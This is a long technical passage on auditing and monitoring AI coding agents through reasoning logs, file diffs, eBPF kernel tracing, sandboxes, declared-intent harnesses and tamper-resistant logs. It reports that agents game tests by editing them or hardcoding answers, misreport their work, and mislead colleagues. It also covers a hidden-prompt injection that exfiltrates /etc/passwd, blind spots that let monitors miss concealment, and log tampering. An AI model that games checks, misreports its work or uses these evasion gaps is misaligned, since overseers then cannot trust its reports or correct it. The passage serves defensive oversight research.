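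These results are weak evidence of how much time the schema would save in a real investigation. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they ran the test only once. They compared the schema with plain JSON rather than an established audit product, and they acknowledge that part of the improvement came from the search software. The comparison was also uneven, because the structured query included the exact rule name, `destructive_command_check`, while the text search used general terms. A text search for the rule's name might have done much better if the plain log contained it. When the researchers replayed real coding runs, they found no delegation or approval events, so those fields would often be empty in such work.

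Elastic came to a similar conclusion through practice. The first version of its script stored little beyond the user's identity and the raw description from Cursor. The command had different names in different types of event, which made it hard to search the logs and build dashboards. The team moved the tool name, command, file path and a few other details into fixed fields and kept the raw description as a fallback. Elastic didn't run a controlled test, but its evidence comes from people searching real logs, which the Flight Recorder's evaluation lacks.

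### Whether to store the model's reasoning

The Singapore Consensus asks for reasoning traces in the log, while the Flight Recorder excludes them as unstable, private and sometimes barred by contract. Instability is a good reason to keep reasoning out of searchable fields, because an alarm that depends on a certain phrase could stop working when the provider updates the model. But a person can read reasoning in any format, so instability alone is a weak reason to discard it. Privacy is a stronger reason, because reasoning can repeat anything the model has read, including customer records. However, commands and outputs can contain the same data, and the Flight Recorder encrypts those instead of discarding them. If a contract forbids logging the reasoning, changing how it is stored does not help.

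Providers often encrypt the reasoning, as in the session files of Codex and Claude Code, which limits the choice of what to record. A deployer should therefore ask the provider separately whether it may keep the reasoning and whether it will be able to read it. If the deployer expects to need the text after an incident, it should also ask how long the provider will keep the decryption key.

Sharif offers an optional hash of the reasoning as a compromise. If someone later produces the text, the hash can show whether it matches the original. The hash is useless if nobody kept a copy of the text, and a harness that receives only an encrypted block can hash only that block.

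Where the contract allows it, the best default is to store whatever reasoning the harness receives and label it as full text, a summary or an encrypted block. Without the label, an investigator might mistake a summary for the full reasoning and conclude that the model never considered a risk that the summary left out. The reasoning should also have its own field, because it may not be the true reason for the call.

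The case for storing reasoning also depends on where the agent runs. Elastic says that leaving out prompts and responses made it easier to win over its engineers, and it argues that incident responders ultimately need to know what the agent did. Leaving them out makes sense on an employee's laptop, where the log would otherwise include the employee's conversations. It makes less sense for an agent that runs unattended on a company's servers, because no employee was watching who could explain what the agent was trying to do.

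## Observing what a command did to the machine

There are two ways to record the effects of a command such as `python3 tidy.py`. The harness can compare the files on disk before and after each call, or a monitor in the operating system can record what the script does while it runs. Neither method depends on how the agent words its command.

Neither method depends on the agent's own account of its work, which can be wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

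### Comparing files before and after a call

The EPISTEME harness, built by Bobadilla and colleagues, hashes the files in the workspace (the folder where the agent works) before a call, runs the command, and hashes them again. If a file's two hashes differ, its contents changed, and a file that appears in only one of the two lists is new or deleted. The harness keeps the line-by-line differences, which it can also check against the purpose the agent declared. For `tidy.py`, the result might be:

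```
changed:  tests/test_totals.py
          - assert total == 118
          + assert total == 120
deleted:  .cache/  (214 files)
```

An investigator now knows that both changes happened, which the exit code of 0 could not establish. The comparison does not show which files the script read, and reading a file can itself be harmful. Leaks of secrets such as API keys made up 17% of the harmful operations in the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. The comparison also includes changes that other people and programs made during the call. If the user saved a file in an editor while the script was running, that edit would appear among the agent's effects.

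The result also depends on which files the harness compares. Git, the version-control program that most coding projects use, can list changes, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it misses files outside the project's repository and files the developer has set it to ignore, which often include caches. Harm outside the project folder featured in 42% of the incidents and attacks. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete. Tracking every file the agent can reach would cover the files Git misses, but would require scanning and hashing far more data.

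Some filesystems, the software that organises files on a disk, can instead take a snapshot, which preserves the current files and uses extra space only for later changes. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses snapshots to restore an agent's working environment after a crash, and reports that a snapshot in one such filesystem, ZFS, took at most 22 milliseconds. Saving a whole virtual machine takes longer. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured 840 milliseconds for one product and 1,072 for another. Most of that time was spent on memory and restarting the machine, and little on files. An audit log rarely needs a copy of memory, so file snapshots are usually the better choice.

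Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that records changes as they happen. It sits between the agent and the real files and holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also keeps a journal of the files the agent modifies, deletes or renames, with a marker after each command, so software can list one command's changes without scanning the disk. In a test that involved building and editing the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary Linux filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to save more than 100,000 files at the end.

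The researchers also tested whether an agent would use this information. They prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a build or a code check, had a hidden destructive effect. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten. When YoloFS showed it what each command had changed, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder. Claude noticed that deletion but considered it normal for a deployment. Even with a complete list of effects, someone still has to judge whether they were appropriate.

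### Tracing a command in the kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to the hardware. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. On Linux, for example, `openat` opens a file, `execve` starts a program and `connect` opens a network connection. A monitor that records these requests can observe `tidy.py` without analyzing its Python code.

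On Linux, developers can build such a monitor with eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches a program to an event, such as any use of `execve`. The kernel checks that the program will finish and will not misuse memory, and then runs it each time the event occurs. Nobody has to modify the agent. For `tidy.py`, the main events might be as follows, with invented times:

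```
14:03:07.214  sh       execve    python3 tidy.py
14:03:07.251  python3  openat    tidy.py               read
14:03:07.262  python3  openat    tests/test_totals.py  read
14:03:07.263  python3  openat    tests/test_totals.py  write
14:03:07.270  python3  unlinkat  .cache/...            first of 214 deletions
14:03:08.405  python3  unlinkat  .cache/               folder removed
14:03:08.412  python3  exit      0
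```

The trace adds the order of events, the files the script read and the process responsible for each change. If the user edited another file at the same moment, that edit would come from a different process. The trace contains no network connections. If the monitor covers every system call that can send data, the full record of this call could contain "network: none found" instead of "not monitored".

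A trace like this records that the script opened the test for writing but not what it wrote, so it does not show that 118 became 120. It can also suggest a change where there was none. If the agent runs `tidy.py` a second time, the test no longer contains "== 118", so the script writes the same text back. The trace again records that the script opened the test for writing, but the file comparison finds no difference.

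### How AgentSight links events to the model

A kernel trace shows that Python started, but not which model output led to it. AgentSight, the monitor built by Zheng and colleagues, makes that connection in four steps:

1. It reads the agent's conversation with the model. The agent encrypts this traffic, so a monitor on the network could not read it. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the encryption library on the agent's machine, at the functions `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. The probes copy outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption.
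2. It traces the agent's processes. Whenever the agent or one of its descendants starts a process, AgentSight adds the process to a tree, and a filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the tree.
3. It joins the two records using three clues. Process lineage connects an event to the agent through the tree. Timing connects it to a model response that arrived shortly before, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the response in the system calls that follow.
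4. It sends the joined trace to a second model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

All three clues would link the start of `python3 tidy.py` to the response that requested it. The later events are harder to link. The response does not mention `tests/test_totals.py`, because the agent named that file two calls earlier, when it wrote the script. The last deletions happen more than a second after the response, outside the time window. Lineage still links these events to the response, because the response started the Python process that made the changes.

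Lineage is less useful when the agent keeps one shell open across many calls. A command built into the shell, such as `echo`, does not start a new process, so its writes come from the same shell process as those of other built-in commands. Only timing and names can then separate one call from the next. Zheng and colleagues give no rule for when the clues conflict, so an investigator should keep the raw events as well as the joined trace.

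The probes in the first step copy messages as the agent sends and receives them, so any reasoning the provider has separately encrypted remains unreadable.

### Overhead and accuracy

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs of each. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested AgentSight on similar tasks, with a newer version of Claude Code and five runs of each. They also tested their own monitor, AgentLoupe, which tracks effects over longer periods.

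| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight added less than 5% overhead in every case, which most operators could probably accept. The exact figures are uncertain because model response times vary and there were few runs. With part of AgentLoupe switched off, compilation even finished 0.1% faster than with no monitor.

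There is much less evidence that AgentSight detects attacks. In one case study, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model correctly judged the behaviour to be an attack. The other two case studies covered an agent stuck in a loop and six agents getting in each other's way. None of the three includes a false-positive rate, so they don't show how often the second model would flag ordinary work.

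Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for the narrower claim that kernel tracing can detect whether anything changed. Their system uses eBPF to decide whether an agent's turn (one model response and the tool calls that follow) left a lasting change to files or processes. They checked its decisions against 2,063 turns they had labelled by hand. The system missed none of the 575 turns that changed files and wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the rest. It made no errors in detecting process changes. All the turns came from one agent on one benchmark, and the researchers did not test whether the system could identify the cause of a change.

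### Effects that appear after the agent has finished

An agent can schedule actions for later. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to the schedule of cron, the Linux program that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, cron runs the script, which gives an attacker remote control of the machine. AgentSight would miss the attack because cron is not a descendant of the agent, so the kernel filter discards its events. Even without the filter, AgentSight would miss it because an hour is far outside the time window.

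AgentLoupe handles this case by labeling processes and files. When the agent sends a prompt to the model, AgentLoupe gives the agent's process a label that identifies the exchange. Any file that process writes gets the same label, as does any process that later opens or runs the file. When cron ran the script, the label identified the exchange that had produced it. In a second test, one session planted a command in an instruction file and a later session obeyed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. It would also trace `tidy.py` to the exchange that produced it if a scheduled job ran the script overnight.

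Labels can also spread too far. If thousands of programs read a file the agent once edited, they could all appear to be acting for the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains and that they have not measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones. An investigator should treat a label as a lead, because a process that opened a file did not necessarily act on its contents.

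### Blind spots

Some effects escape both methods, and others appear in the record but are hard to attribute to the right call.

| Blind spot | Comparing files | Tracing the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A command changes a file and restores it within one call | Finds no difference | Records the writes, but usually not the temporary contents |
| A command changes a remote system | Finds nothing | Records the connection, but not what the remote system did |
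| Two calls run at the same time | Attributes each call's changes to both | Can separate them by process, but timing may suggest the wrong call |
| A background process keeps working after the call returns | Misses later changes or attributes them to the next call | Follows the agent's descendants, but may miss jobs that another program starts |
| The command touches a very large number of files | Takes longer to scan and hash them | Produces more events than a person can read, and may lose some |

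The first row is the most worrying for an investigator who suspects deliberate concealment. An agent could switch off a failing test, run the test suite and switch the test back on, all in one call. The passing result would be misleading, and a file comparison would reveal nothing wrong. Crab is designed to ignore such temporary changes because it only needs to restore the final state. Some of its "false positives" were turns in which a command wrote a file and then deleted it, which an auditor might well want to see. YoloFS records that a command opened a file for writing, but it keeps only the file's contents at the end of the command.

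Remote effects need evidence from outside the machine. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that can undo mistakes by taking a snapshot around each action, which adds about 1.8 seconds per operation. According to the paper, restoring files cannot take back a web request. If the agent has rented a cloud server, for example, someone has to tell the cloud provider to shut it down. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds that external effects remain out of reach even for systems that save a whole virtual machine.

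*ACRFence* (2026) proposes a separate log for irreversible tool calls, such as payments. Software between the agent and the tool records the tool's name, its arguments and details of the environment from eBPF monitors. This works best for typed tools. If a script sends a payment request from inside a shell call, the software records the shell call but not the payment, so an investigator would still need the payment service's records.

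The simplest remedy for parallel calls is to run each call alone if it might change files. For agents that work side by side, YoloFS, from Zhong and colleagues, can instead give each agent its own view of the files. The harness then knows which agent made a change, but someone still has to merge the results.

A high volume of events takes up storage and can also cause some events to be lost silently. When AgentSight monitored the team of six agents, 3,153 events remained after merging. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 kilobytes of each encrypted record, and marks the records it has cut short or partly lost. Any tracer should mark such gaps, because an investigator might otherwise read a missing event as proof that nothing happened. An operator can reduce the amount to review by looking first at calls that left a lasting change. Wu and colleagues found that between 70% and 87% of turns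 left none, depending on the agent and the task. However, this approach would skip the agent that switched a test off and on again.

### Sandboxes without network access

Operators can remove some of these blind spots by limiting what a command can do. Bobadilla and colleagues run every EPISTEME command in a sandbox, which confines it to the workspace and cuts off the network. A command cannot change a remote system or edit files elsewhere, so any lasting effect must be in the folder that the harness compares. The harness also writes its log outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter it. The sandbox does not help with changes that a command reverses before it finishes.

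Sandbox restrictions make many ordinary tasks impossible. An agent with no network cannot download a package, push code to a shared repository or query a live service. It may also need access to files outside the workspace, where programs often keep their settings. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox did not suit the work, including cases where it blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Repeated requests to leave the sandbox led some users to turn it off altogether.

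Codex first tries commands in a sandbox and, if they fail, asks the user for permission to run them outside it. On 112 routine file tasks, it averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code, largely because it had to repeat blocked commands. The repeated command runs without the restrictions that made its effects easy to observe. The log should therefore record whether each attempt ran inside the sandbox, and the harness should trace the attempts that did not.

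An agent that only edits and tests code can often work without a network if someone first installs the packages it needs. But remote effects are the purpose of an agent that deploys software or answers customers, so its operator cannot simply cut off the network.

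## Requiring the agent to state its reason before it acts

File comparisons and kernel traces can show that `tidy.py` changed a test, but not why the agent ran it. The most direct way to get a reason into the log is to make the agent give one. Bobadilla and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology built the EPISTEME harness, which prevents an agent from running a shell command until it declares what the command is for.

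### How EPISTEME handles a command

An ordinary shell tool takes one argument, the command. EPISTEME's shell tool also requires a free-text reason and a type chosen from a list of seven.

| Type | What the agent is declaring | File changes that fit the type |
|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | Looking at something to understand it | None |
| `test-hypothesis` | An experiment to confirm or refute a belief | None |
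| `verify` | Repeating a known check on finished work | None |
| `setup` | Preparing the environment | Any |
| `change-state` | A lasting change that is part of the result | Any |
| `revert` | Undoing a change that proved wrong | Only to files that a `change-state` call changed earlier |
| `cleanup` | Removing temporary files | Only deletions of files the agent created |

Each call then goes through five steps:

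1. The harness checks the declaration. If the type is missing or not on the list, or the reason is shorter than 20 characters, the command does not run. The model gets an error message and has to try again, and the harness records the failed attempt.
2. The harness runs the command in a sandbox.
3. It compares the files in the workspace before and after.
4. A checker compares the declared type with the file changes and records any problems, which EPISTEME calls findings.
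5. The harness adds the declaration, the command, its output, the file changes and the findings to a journal outside the workspace, where the agent can't edit them.

The length rule only stops an agent from leaving the reason blank. "Fixing the test suite" has 21 characters and would pass. Requiring the reason first matters more, because the agent has to commit to it before seeing the result. However, the harness writes its journal entry only after the command finishes, so a crash before then could lose the reason.

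The checker has three kinds of finding. A contradiction means the file changes prove the declared type false. A warning means something looks wrong but isn't proven to be, as when a command declared read-only contains `rm`. A protected finding means the call changed a file the operator had marked for attention, such as a test, whatever type the agent declared.

### The `sed` command, step by step

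For the `sed` command from the first section, which switches off line 22 of a test file, the journal entry might look like this, with an invented reason and line of code:

```
type:      test-hypothesis
reason:    Switch off one check briefly, to see whether
           the other tests pass
command:   sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py
exit:      0
effects:   test.py changed at line 22
           - assert parse("") == []
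           + # assert parse("") == []
findings:  contradiction: read-only type, but a file changed
           warning: read-only type, but command contains "sed -i"
           protected: test.py changed
```

The agent declared an experiment that would change nothing, but the `-i` option makes `sed` write its result back to the file, and the comparison shows that it did. The declared type is therefore false, and the checker can establish this without interpreting the agent's words.

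An honest agent could still easily pick the wrong type, because none of the seven quite fits a temporary change to a file. `test-hypothesis` allows no changes, and `change-state` means a lasting one. Bobadilla and colleagues accept that a contradiction doesn't by itself establish cheating, and the journal's report lists contradicted calls separately to give a reviewer a place to start.

Small differences in how the agent makes the edit would change the findings. If it used EPISTEME's file-editing tool, there would be no contradiction, because that tool requires a reason but not a type, and the harness itself labels every edit `change-state`. If the agent switched the line off and on again within one shell call, only the warning about `sed -i` would remain.

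EPISTEME can also run as a guardrail that refuses a command declared read-only if the command's text contains an operation that changes files. The guardrail would stop the `sed` command before it ran. It would let through `python3 tidy.py` with the type `verify`, because that text contains no such operation, and the contradiction would appear only after the script ran. If the agent declared `change-state` and gave the reason "update an outdated total", the type would be correct, but a reviewer would have to decide whether the total was outdated.

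### The test on impossible tasks

To test EPISTEME, Bobadilla and colleagues needed runs in which an agent had certainly cheated, so they used the benchmark described in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). Each task asks the agent to write a function that follows a description and passes some tests, but the benchmark's designers altered the tests to conflict with the description. In one task, the correct count of numbers in a range is 2, but the altered test expects 3. No correct function can pass, so the right response is to report the faulty test. An agent that passes has either changed the tests or tailored its code to them.

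The benchmark has 206 such tasks, half with one wrong expected value and half with two tests that contradict each other. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, each attempted all of them. Server errors or timeouts stopped 12 of the 412 runs, and the agent had not cheated in any of those. The agent cheated in 49 of the other 400.

For each of the 49 runs, the researchers located the calls the agent used to cheat. Two people then judged whether the agent had admitted the cheat in its declared reasons, without knowing which model had written them or what the checker had found. They agreed on 46 runs and settled the other three by discussion.

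| Model | Completed runs | Cheating runs | Admitted in a reason | Contradicted by the checker | Exposed either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 14 | 1 | 78% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 30 | 2 | 97% |
| Both | 400 | 49 | 44 | 3 | 90% |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined rate is 78% to 96%. In four of the cheating runs, the original test file was broken, so the agent may have been repairing it. Without those runs the rate is 89%.

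Many of the admissions were blunt, such as one that began, "Replace the incorrect formula with a hardcoded lookup table of expected values". In three of the five runs that escaped, the agent edited a test but its reason only described the problem, as in "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." In the other two, the agent also changed its code and gave only a general reason. One of these two programs contained fixed answers for three of the test inputs.

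### What the 90% depends on

The agents had admitted the cheating in every exposed run, including the three that the checker contradicted. Without the free-text reasons, the automatic check would have exposed 3 of 49 runs (6%).

In 33 of the cheating runs, the agent left the tests alone and tailored its code to them, always with a file-editing tool that carried no declared type, so the check had little to examine. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring a type for file edits too. This would help when an agent changes a test and calls it an experiment, but it would probably not help with those 33 runs. An agent that writes a lookup table into its program is making a lasting change to the result, so `change-state` would be a true description. For the 16 runs in which the agent altered a test, a simple rule that flags any change to the test file would work without requiring the agent to declare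 a type.

The agents also had no stated motive to hide what they were doing. The system prompt contained only instructions for using the harness, and the findings had no effect on the run. Agents behave differently when being candid works against their goals. *Trilemma* (2026) gave agents a task they wanted but could claim only by misleading a colleague, revealing a confidential reason or refusing to explain. In one condition with 100 agents, 28 made false claims and another 38 misdirected their colleagues. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that a statement was false, then concluded that "it's not a lie". The setting is artificial and involves office messages instead of shell commands, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent with something to lose would be as open as Mistral was.

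It is also unclear how much the declarations added to an ordinary transcript, because the study did not run the same agents without them. In the closest comparison, from the benchmark's own paper, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini asked two Claude models to read transcripts of agents that had cheated but had not been required to explain each call. On the kind of task EPISTEME used, the Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating. The studies used different agents and readers, so this doesn't show that declarations are useless, but 90% with declarations is not obviously an improvement.

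The same Claude models detected only 42% to 65% of cheating on larger tasks that involved several files. Declarations might help more there, but they wouldn't help against every excuse. In one of these tasks, an agent had to stop some software from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test expected the outdated value. The agent wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", which convinced the Claude model monitoring it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The same justification in a `reason` field would probably have convinced many reviewers.

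An investigator would also have a harder job than the two raters, who judged calls that the researchers had already identified as cheating. Half of Mistral's runs had 16 or more calls, and the longest Qwen run had 144. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the 351 runs without cheating, so it is hard to say how much honest work an investigator would have to read to find the admissions.

### How truthful stated reasons are

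Most evidence on stated reasons comes from the reasoning text that models write before they answer, not from a required field in a tool call. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations.

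Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a weaker model that read an agent's reasoning detected cheating on coding tasks far better than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. They also found that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them while it continues to misbehave. Similarly, if a developer trained an agent to avoid admissions in its journal of declared reasons, the journal might look cleaner even if the agent cheated just as often.

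*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this type of experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered with and without a hint, and Young measured how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that encouraged agreement with the user.

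Young also searched the text for words that acknowledged the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the models' private thinking but only 28.6% of their answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although answers are also shorter and leave out a lot for that reason alone. Either way, the gap is a bad sign for declared reasons, which are short statements written for a reader and so resemble answers more than private thinking. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence about a model's reasoning by its distance from the actual computation, starting with the closest: internal activity, the raw reasoning, a provider's summary, and the explanation given to the user. Each step can lose information or add distortions. A declared reason seems closest to the explanation given to the user.

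A stated reason can also be incomplete because the model never wrote the real one down. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, tested what models can do without any written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person more than three minutes, and the task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year. Choosing a shell command often takes less thought than such tasks. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), fewer than 18% of the reasoning steps written by general-purpose models were necessary to their answers on sentiment and maths questions. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. How far an operator can trust a stated reason therefore depends on the model, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

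The reasoning of leading models is becoming harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than before, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Operators often can't read the raw reasoning at all, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), some of Anthropic's models returned none by default in May 2026. A declared reason may then be the only readable statement of purpose in the log. That makes it more valuable but also harder to check, because the investigator lacks the reasoning that might have shown it to be false.

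Many of the false reasons agents give will be honest mistakes. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the claims that coding agents made while fixing bugs. It found that 5.5% of their claims about what the task required were faulty, compared with 13.5% of claims about how the existing code worked and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work. A reason given before a call, such as "Delete the cache to fix the failing test", is often a prediction about how a fix will work, so it may be wrong without being a lie.

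A sensible approach is to treat a declared reason as something the agent did, not as a record of how it decided. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) takes this approach with an agent that had to decide which customers a company could legitimately contact. Over thirty runs, the agent wrote 108 passages explaining why it would not use doubtful records. The study quotes them to show that the agent could justify its choices, but bases its conclusions on the logged actions.

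### Testing a declaration against the record

Bobadilla and colleagues reply to these doubts that each declaration is a claim someone can test, though they do not claim that declarations make an agent honest. If a log states no purpose, an investigator has no claim about purpose to disprove.

Some claims are easier to check than others. A declared type is easy to test against file changes. A free-text reason is harder to test, and EPISTEME's checker ignores its content, but the reason often implies something about later calls. If the agent switched off line 22 "briefly, to see whether the other tests pass", it should run the tests next and then restore the line. A reviewer can look for both actions. Claims about past actions can be checked too. One of the agents in *Trilemma* told its colleagues that it had already sent its explanation to someone called Mary, but its messages showed that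 it had not.

Software can do some of this checking. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied the reports that agents write when they finish a task. Of 435 reports from real sessions, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In one session, an agent said its change ensured that certain database tables existed, but the routine it had added discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The researchers built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points more than the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The study covered only reports written after the work, but the method could apply equally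 well to reasons given in advance.

But the record has to contain the relevant facts. Yang and colleagues examined 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. They could not classify 56 of them because the records did not establish the state of the work.

The person or model doing the checking also has to understand the subject. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three OpenAI models security analyses of computer code, along with the code and the correct answers. The panel recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and usually called the others partly or wholly right. A checker could be misled in the same way by a declared reason that depends on a technical argument, even if nobody meant to deceive it.

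### Claims about remote systems

EPISTEME cuts off the network, which avoids the hardest case, actions that affect only remote systems. If an operator restored the connection without changing the checker, an agent could cancel a customer's order with a web request and change no local file. The checker would find no contradiction if the agent had falsely declared `collect-info`, but it would issue a warning if the agent had honestly declared `change-state`, because it treats a `change-state` call as suspicious when it detects no change.

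A kernel trace would record the connection, but usually not whether the agent had read the order or cancelled it. The harness needs evidence from the service to test the agent's claim about which it did.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) is a system that checks tool calls against an organisation's rules. Before a call runs, it reads the remote system's current state directly and works out the facts that the rules depend on, so an agent can't satisfy a rule requiring customer approval by stating that the customer approved. LEANGUARD does this to decide whether to allow a call, but an auditor could use the same method to test an agent's declaration, by comparing the remote system's state before and after the call.

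Comparing a service's state before and after a call works best for typed tools, where a developer can write an adapter for each service. A shell command can contact any service on the internet, including those without an adapter. Even with an adapter, someone else might change the record between the two readings, and some effects don't change any state the adapter can read. For example, an agent that declares `collect-info` but puts a customer's address in a search query discloses the address without changing the search engine's public state. For shell commands with network access, an operator should therefore treat a read-only declaration as untested unless the service's own records support it.

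### Inferring alignment from the user's request

Another approach is to check whether the call follows from what the user wanted, regardless of the purpose the agent states. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents a system called ProvenanceGuard, which uses a language model to make three checks before each call that could change something.

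- The tool must suit the task. If the user says "request $30 from Daniel", a tool that sends money to Daniel fails.
- Each value that should come from the context must be traceable to it. A rent payment of $1,700 passes if the user mentioned two months at $850, while $300 fails if the user said $30.
- The context must leave only one reasonable action. If the user says "handle it" about an overdue parking ticket, the agent could pay, dispute it or ask, so the system blocks the payment. The model making this check doesn't see the proposed call, which prevents it from simply justifying the agent's choice.

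She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a model a single direct question about whether the call was aligned, using 11 models for each method. On one benchmark, made up mostly of vague requests, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of bad runs, compared with 44.3% for the direct question. On another, with a wider mix of errors, it missed 18.7% compared with 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer good runs on the second benchmark, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. On the first, it interrupted 14.5% compared with 10.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference, but there were only 34 good runs.

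These results are better than any from EPISTEME's automatic check, but ProvenanceGuard addresses a different problem. It checks for misunderstandings of the user's request, and it works on typed tools with clear arguments. It does not check text or code that the agent composes itself, because such content has no source to trace. The agent usually composes shell commands itself, so ProvenanceGuard would have little to check in `python3 tidy.py`.

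ProvenanceGuard also depends on a form of declared intent. It uses the agent's own plan, which states the purpose of each step, to decide whether a tool suits the task. If the plan has already departed from the request, a call that fits the plan can still pass. The benchmarks did not include plans, so the evaluation used ones that GPT-5 reconstructed from the calls, and results may differ with plans that agents write themselves. The reasons that EPISTEME requires agents to give could supply this missing input.

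Other systems try to keep the agent's words out of the decision altogether. *PACE* (2026) derives permissions covering purpose, resources, budget and expiry from the user's authenticated request alone, so nothing the model writes can widen them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares each call with earlier runs known to be legitimate. Both protect better than a declared reason when a malicious web page has taken control of an agent, since the page could dictate the reason as well as the command. But PACE relies on a tool's definition to list the tool's effects, and a shell's definition can't list what a script will do.

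Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that such systems lack a shared definition of success. They compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a machine. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the program, and a secure agent should likewise preserve the user's intent all the way to the final action. They call this intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four requirements:

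- Instruction integrity: every action results from an instruction by an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: sensitive data does not reach unauthorised destinations.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant content in the material an agent reads does not sway its decisions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what its documentation describes.

Tool integrity resembles EPISTEME's check in that both compare declared behaviour with actual behaviour, but for tool integrity the declaration comes from the tool's developer, not the agent. Qu and colleagues assessed 11 existing defences, and none fully met all four requirements. They anticipate the objection that the standard is too strict for real systems, and reply that a standard is useful as a reference even if nobody can fully meet it yet.

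The definition is less complete for an agent that misbehaves without an attacker. Judgment integrity requires that the agent's decision stay the same when someone adds irrelevant content to the material it reads. Formally, J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d is the material, δ is the added content, and J is the decision. An agent that comments out line 22 whether or not anyone has tampered with what it reads satisfies the equation, and it can trace its action to a real instruction to make the tests pass.

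## Making changes and gaps in the record detectable

Declared reasons, file comparisons and kernel traces are useful evidence only if nobody can change or delete them without detection. The agent may try to tamper with them. Brömme (2026) reports in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. An intruder or the agent's operator may also want to rewrite the record.

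### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If the agent's shell can write to the folder that holds the log, one command can erase the log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore recommends that the harness keep the log and any active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. If the log were in the agent's workspace, the harness would also accidentally erase the latest entries when it restored an earlier copy of the workspace to undo the agent's mistakes.

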